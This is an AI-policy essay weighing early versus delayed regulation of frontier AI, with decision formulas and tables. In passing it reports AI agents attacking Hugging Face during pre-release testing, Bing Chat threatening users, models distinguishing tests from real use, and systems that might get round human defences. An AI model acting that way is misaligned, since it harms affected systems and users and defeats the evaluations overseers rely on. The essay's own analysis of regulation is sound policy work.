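By September 2026 the complaint had changed. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (The American Prospect), Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call mass panic the most hostile setting for sound policy and ask why Congress doesn't just use existing laws. They also object that Amodei's plan would let the largest AI companies coordinate, which they regard as forming a cartel.

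Existing law covers many present harms. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* gives two examples: fair-lending law applies when software assesses a borrower, and discrimination law applies when software helps decide whom to hire. It quotes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying there is no AI exception to the laws on the books. The digital rights group EFF welcomed her proposal to use Section 5 of the FTC's founding act, one of the agency's general powers, against AI companies over their treatment of workers and privacy.

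Enforcement is harder. *Taking further agency action on AI*, from the Center for American Progress, finds wide agreement that agencies should use the laws they have, but says that what this means in practice "remains murky". In the AI Now Institute's *AI could disrupt the election*, managing director Sarah Myers West points out that many agencies need more funding for the extra work and that court challenges threaten their powers. The laws in these examples also apply when a company uses AI on customers or workers, and none requires a developer to report a training run or let outsiders test a model before release. The Hugging Face attack happened before any release. Existing law can therefore substitute well for new rules on hiring software, but poorly for rules on inspecting frontier models.

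### Credibility after a plateau

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, thinks AI will keep advancing in the long run but may stall for a while, either because investors lose patience or because researchers need a new method. During a stall, officials would stop believing the people who had given dramatic warnings, and they might then dismiss the next warning even if it was sound.

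Danger could build up unnoticed while AI progress stalled. Chips would keep getting cheaper, so a new method could improve very quickly once it appeared. Businesses would also have built AI into their work, so they could adopt the next generation, with its faults, much faster than the first. Leicht asks readers to imagine that today's models had arrived when computing was 100 times cheaper. Epoch AI says chip performance for the same money improves by 49% a year. At that rate, computing would take more than 11 years to become 100 times cheaper. A three-year stall would make it only about 3.3 times cheaper, which would matter but would not overwhelm a prepared regulator.

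Something like his scenario occurred in 2025, when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 disappointed people. City Journal declared that progress was slowing, ridiculed the *AI 2027* scenario and used both points to reject the safety movement's whole agenda. Stronger models followed, so the movement's forecasts ended up looking more accurate than City Journal's.

A forecast can lose credibility even if AI progress doesn't plateau. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) reviews a later scenario, AI 2040, and finds its economics unconvincing even if one accepts its technological assumptions. He therefore doubts its policy recommendations too, and compares this to the courtroom doctrine that a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lied about one thing. His reaction is natural, but unconvincing economics isn't evidence against testing models for cyberattacks.

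If a forecaster warns of a danger that has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive by then, and critics will call even an honest warning a false alarm. The best protection is to state the 20% at the start. Leicht similarly advises openly acknowledging that progress may plateau, and building agencies that can track the field, because they will be useful whichever way progress goes.

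### Rules that have to spread

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a law regulating every AI system above a fixed level of ability would require more supervision over time. Only a few companies could build such a system when the law passed. But he estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a given set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, with a plausible range from threefold to thirtyfold. More companies and countries would therefore be able to afford that level of ability each year, and the regulator would have to watch all of them. It would monitor specialised chips and large data centres at first, and ordinary hardware later. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, Hanson sees a risk that the regulator would end up supervising most computing, and that enforcement would come to need something close to a world government.

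His tenfold figure is for the cost of using a model, and the cost of training one has fallen more slowly. According to figures from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, better chips and algorithms together cut training costs 3.5-fold a year.

| Years after the law passes | Cost of reaching the same ability, falling 3.5-fold a year | Falling tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
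| 1 | $29 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $8.2 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $2.3 million | $100,000 |

Even at the slower rate, a law written for a handful of companies would apply to many medium-sized ones after three years. Regulating only each year's most capable models avoids this, and Hanson accepts that this approach makes sense if stronger systems can keep weaker ones in check. But if the rules hold the leaders back, others catch up and the group near the top grows anyway.

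Miotti starts from the same trend and reaches the opposite conclusion. Building dangerous AI still takes data centres that satellites can see and chips that a few firms make. That might change within years, so he wants an agreement while inspectors can still enforce one. Both are right about the trend. A fixed limit on AI ability gives people time, but it gets harder to enforce every year. It is worth having only if people use that time, for instance to repair the weak networks that AI attackers exploit.

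### The costs of waiting

Each of these costs has a counterpart that a government risks by waiting.

| | If governments act too early | If they wait too long |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Firms do paperwork for a danger that hasn't arrived | Firms rebuild finished products to meet sudden rules |
| Benefits | Some useful models arrive late | Officials withdraw models after a scare |
| Money and expertise | Specialists spend time on the wrong risk | Agencies recruit in an emergency, when companies want the same people |
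| Attention | Present harms get less of it | A crisis pushes everything else aside |
| Credibility | People who gave the warning look alarmist | Officials who dismissed it look negligent |
| Scope | Rules spread to ever smaller developers | Too many developers exist for anyone to monitor |

A government that waits can still end up with strict rules. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction. Supporters of AI would then lose more than they gained by resisting modest rules. Wimbish and Dayen's remark about panic supports the same conclusion, because Congress can avoid legislating in a panic only by acting before one starts or after it ends.

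Qureshi's nuclear example also fits better here than in his argument against premature regulation, because in his own telling the approvals stopped after an accident. It shows how long an overreaction can last, but not that earlier rules would have done the same damage. Better rules might have prevented the accident that led to the freeze.

A smaller case of improvised restriction occurred in AI in 2026. According to Miotti, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its Mythos model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone, including American users the controls did not target. Officials had no rule designed for a model with dangerous cyber abilities, so they used one written for trade. They imposed this restriction even though the administration opposes restraint on AI.

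## Choosing policy when the projections are uncertain

A government that waits will probably get better evidence, but it then needs time to turn that evidence into law. The risk of waiting therefore depends on how long it takes to pass laws, which links the lead-time premise to the cost premise.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during negotiations and adopted the Act in June 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

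California was much faster. A state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But the same senator had introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, so the whole process took almost two years. Around the time he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of frontier AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that study, recommended more transparency from developers, and SB 53 is mainly a transparency law.

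At METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, the time horizon of the best models grows about 900-fold in the time the EU's law took, and about 3.5-fold in the year that SB 53 took. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise contrast systems that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation that typically takes years. An executive order is quicker than either law, but President Biden's lasted less than 15 months.

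The lead-time premise is therefore much stronger for a broad law like the AI Act than for a narrow one that mostly requires companies to disclose information. A legislature can wait longer for evidence if the law it is considering is short and already drafted.

### A rule for deciding whether to act early

One can combine the two premises in a simple rule. A measure is worth taking now if:

p × r × L > K

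Here p is the chance that the danger arrives before later rules could take effect, r is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, L is the size of the harm, and K is the cost of the measure. L and K must be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars.

Suppose the harm would be 1,000 and a measure would prevent a fifth of it, so r is 0.2. The measure then prevents an expected harm of 200 times p. It is worth taking when p is above 5% if it costs 10, or above 15% if it costs 30.

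| Chance p | Expected harm prevented | Net gain at a cost of 10 | Net gain at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 15% | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 8% | 16 | 6 | −14 |
| 5% | 10 | 0 | −20 |

If evidence of AI failures persuades an official to lower p from 20% to 8%, the cheap measure is still worth taking but the expensive one is not. The critics' argument can therefore be a good reason to reject a licensing scheme but not a reporting duty, even if both sides agree on every fact. The result also depends on how much harm each measure prevents. If the measure costing 30 prevented half of the harm instead of a fifth, it would be worth taking at any p above 6%, and so would still be justified at 8%.

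Lead time enters the rule through p. Suppose the danger has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. If a government could pass a rule within a year of changing its mind, it is exposed for one year, so p is 2% and even the cheap measure isn't worth taking yet. If it would need five years, p is about 9.6% and the cheap measure is worth taking. Two governments with the same forecast can therefore be right to choose differently. An early measure also takes time to come into force, so r should count only the harm it would prevent after that.

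### What the rule leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would be helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

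They are right that no official should put 8% into the formula as if someone had measured it. But a legislature that refuses to estimate p still has to decide, and if it accepts the figures for r, L and K and rejects the measure costing 10, it is acting as if p were below 5%. I would therefore use the rule to find the p at which a measure breaks even, then ask whether the evidence puts the danger clearly above or below it. When the break-even point is 5% and serious estimates run from 1% to 50%, the rule can't settle whether to adopt the measure, but it shows that people need to argue about whether p is above 5%.

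Narayanan and Kapoor also object that some of a policy's harms can't be measured in money. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This objection is stronger against requiring a licence to train models than against public spending on defences, even if the two cost the same.

The rule also ignores whether a mistake can be undone. An engineered pandemic would be irreversible, but policies can be hard to reverse too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that emergency powers over AI could permanently expand government control over what people publish and research. In their own example, though, courts and the executive eventually rolled back American restrictions on encryption software.

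Doing nothing can also have lasting effects. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the internet's early designers built it for a small, trusted community, and that it kept its security weaknesses when it became a commercial network. In 1988 a student released a program that he meant only to count connected machines, and it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Since a mistaken law and a mistaken delay can both have lasting effects, it makes sense to prefer laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

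Waiting for more research can be valuable, but only if the result could change the decision. Suppose a year of research would change p from 20% to either 32% or 8%, with equal chances. If the government takes the measure costing 30 immediately, its expected net gain is 10. If it waits and takes the measure only at 32%, it gains 34 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 17. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the harm the measure would prevent by more than about 22%. For the measure costing 10, waiting gains nothing even if the delay is harmless, because the government would take that measure in either case.

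Another worry is that a large enough L justifies any measure. If L is 1 million instead of 1,000, the measure costing 30 is worth taking when p exceeds 0.015%. No forecaster can confidently exclude a chance that small. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who count every future life lost to extinction can make the harm almost unlimited, and that calculations with infinities lead to absurd conclusions.

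But a huge L doesn't justify a measure that fails to reduce the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophe more likely, because a weakness in one widely used model would expose everyone who relies on it. If they are right, r is negative for such limits, and a larger L strengthens the case against them. The other side of the inequality can also be very large, for example if a ban prevented a universal vaccine. Anyone whose argument depends on an enormous L should therefore have unusually good evidence about r.

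### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues think policymakers will continue to face a dilemma between acting early on thin evidence and waiting too long. An earlier edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition warns that such measures might even be harmful.

They attribute the dilemma partly to how people get evidence about AI. Developers know what went into their models and what problems arose in training, but keep much of this to themselves. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves afterwards, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Better evidence wouldn't solve everything, because a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

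The central argument of Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, is that governments can do something about the shortage of evidence. They think that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They also cite legal advice that companies should avoid creating written records of dangers that opponents could use in court. Careful lawyers will discourage such records unless the law requires them.

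Casper and colleagues add that calls for more evidence have often served to delay action. They print three quotations without attribution and ask readers to guess the subject. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

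The history supports the charge. Bommasani and colleagues note that the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, the year before the doctor testified. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty even though their own research had confirmed the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

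These cases are a better argument for disclosure than for acting on a forecast. In both, companies had the decisive evidence and misled the public about it. AI companies also hold evidence that outsiders need, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic shows, but none has proof of what models will be able to do in 2030. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right. Judging how often a high bar for evidence does harm requires counting false alarms too, which they don't attempt.

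Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they treat it as a reason to adopt process rules now.

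They list 15 such goals, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully met nine, while Britain and the United States had each met one, by setting up an AI institute.

Critics could call this a slippery slope, since the information might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if it did, it would be because legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They also consider the burden on developers light. That is plainly true of registration but less true of independent assessments, which take expert time and require access to the model.

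In the example of waiting for a year of research, knowing the true p raised the expected gain from 10 to 17. A reporting rule that revealed p in time would therefore be worth up to 7, even if it prevented no harm. Casper and colleagues criticise Narayanan and Kapoor for wanting to hold off on speculative risks, but the two groups agree on the value of gathering evidence, since Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies".

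### Four policies under both outcomes

| Policy | If dangerous systems arrive soon | If they arrive much later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that produce evidence | Officials notice the danger earlier, but need other powers to stop it | Developers have done some extra paperwork, and officials have grounds for leaving them alone |
| Duties that start at measured capability levels | Strict duties begin without a new law, provided that tests detect the ability in time | The strict duties never begin, and the cost is mostly that of testing |
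| Resilience | Attacks do less damage, but a system beyond human control might get round the defences | Hospitals, power grids and laboratories are still safer from ordinary threats |
| Pauses and bans | People gain time to prepare, if developers everywhere comply | Useful systems arrive late, and the state has enforcement powers it didn't need |

### Duties that switch on

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones, and to relax if progress slows. Legislators would draft and negotiate the requirements in advance, so most of the delay would be over before the danger appeared. Someone who doubts the projections could support the same law as someone who accepts them, expecting the strict requirements never to take effect.

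Until such laws exist, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specified safety measures if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of these contain such commitments. The Institute for Progress applies the idea to AI that automates AI research. Its proposal would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to new applications or safety work once automated research passed a threshold for severe risk.

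Triggers suit some dangers better than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security and safety policy mainly on demonstrated abilities, but warns against waiting for people to lose their jobs before creating protections for workers. Mass unemployment could develop faster than a government can set up a new support system, and no model test would show exactly when it was about to start.

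The weak point is measurement, because tests can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues therefore want large safety margins. Suppose developers need six months to install the required security. At METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, a time horizon grows about twofold to fourfold in that time, so the trigger would have to be set between a half and a quarter of the dangerous level, even if the tests were accurate. The trigger would also have to apply before release, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

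Someone also has to decide when a model has reached the trigger. In a close case, such as Anthropic's speed-up of 1.97 against a threshold of 2, the company has a stake in the answer, which is a good reason to let independent testers decide.

### Resilience

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor want it to be the centre of AI policy, and they sort the possible measures into four groups. Three of these they call "no regret", because they would help whatever happens to AI:

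- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building up technical expertise in government, research on risks and transparency
- setting up early warning systems and defences against known risks

The remaining group includes releasing open models and having several regulators compete. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend these measures for now, though they admit that the measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. So that part of their programme does depend on a forecast.

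In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology, and AI-assisted searches for security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids. The screening would also help against an attacker who had never used AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly requires measures on automated AI research to be cheap or clearly beneficial even if the research and its risks prove unlikely.

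Resilience worked for the internet in the end, but after a lot of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that patching software, testing it automatically and paying for reports of flaws brought computer worms under control without restricting access to computers. But they concede that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Bommasani and colleagues treat the same years as a missed chance to build security in from the start. With AI, defenders may have less time to catch up, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues expect AI systems to eventually get round human-made defences.

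Resilience also takes time to build, so even a policy that no one would regret in theory can arrive too late. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to repair their systems, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They think this is why governments have neglected resilience.

### Pauses and bans

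Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The extra years would be extremely valuable if their forecast is right. If it is wrong, the loss depends on how much a plan stops. The wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's principles would mean a much smaller loss than the open-ended pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.

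The main doubt is whether a pause would work. Mint reports the objection that nobody could sustain one while the United States and China each fear falling behind. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that adversaries can match the leading models within months, so restrictions can gain only a few months unless governments also control open models and research. But they see some value in a short delay for testing before release, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

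The doubt is about r, the share of the harm that a policy would prevent. Suppose a pause costs 100, the harm is still 1,000, and the pause would prevent half of it if every leading country took part. The pause is then worth taking when p is above 20%. If rivals carried on and the pause prevented only a tenth of the harm, the expected benefit couldn't exceed the cost even if the danger were certain. Losing the rivals' cooperation cuts the expected benefit to a fifth of what it was, whereas lowering p from 20% to 8% cuts it to two-fifths. On these figures, supporters of a pause have more to gain from an agreement that inspectors can check than from a better forecast.
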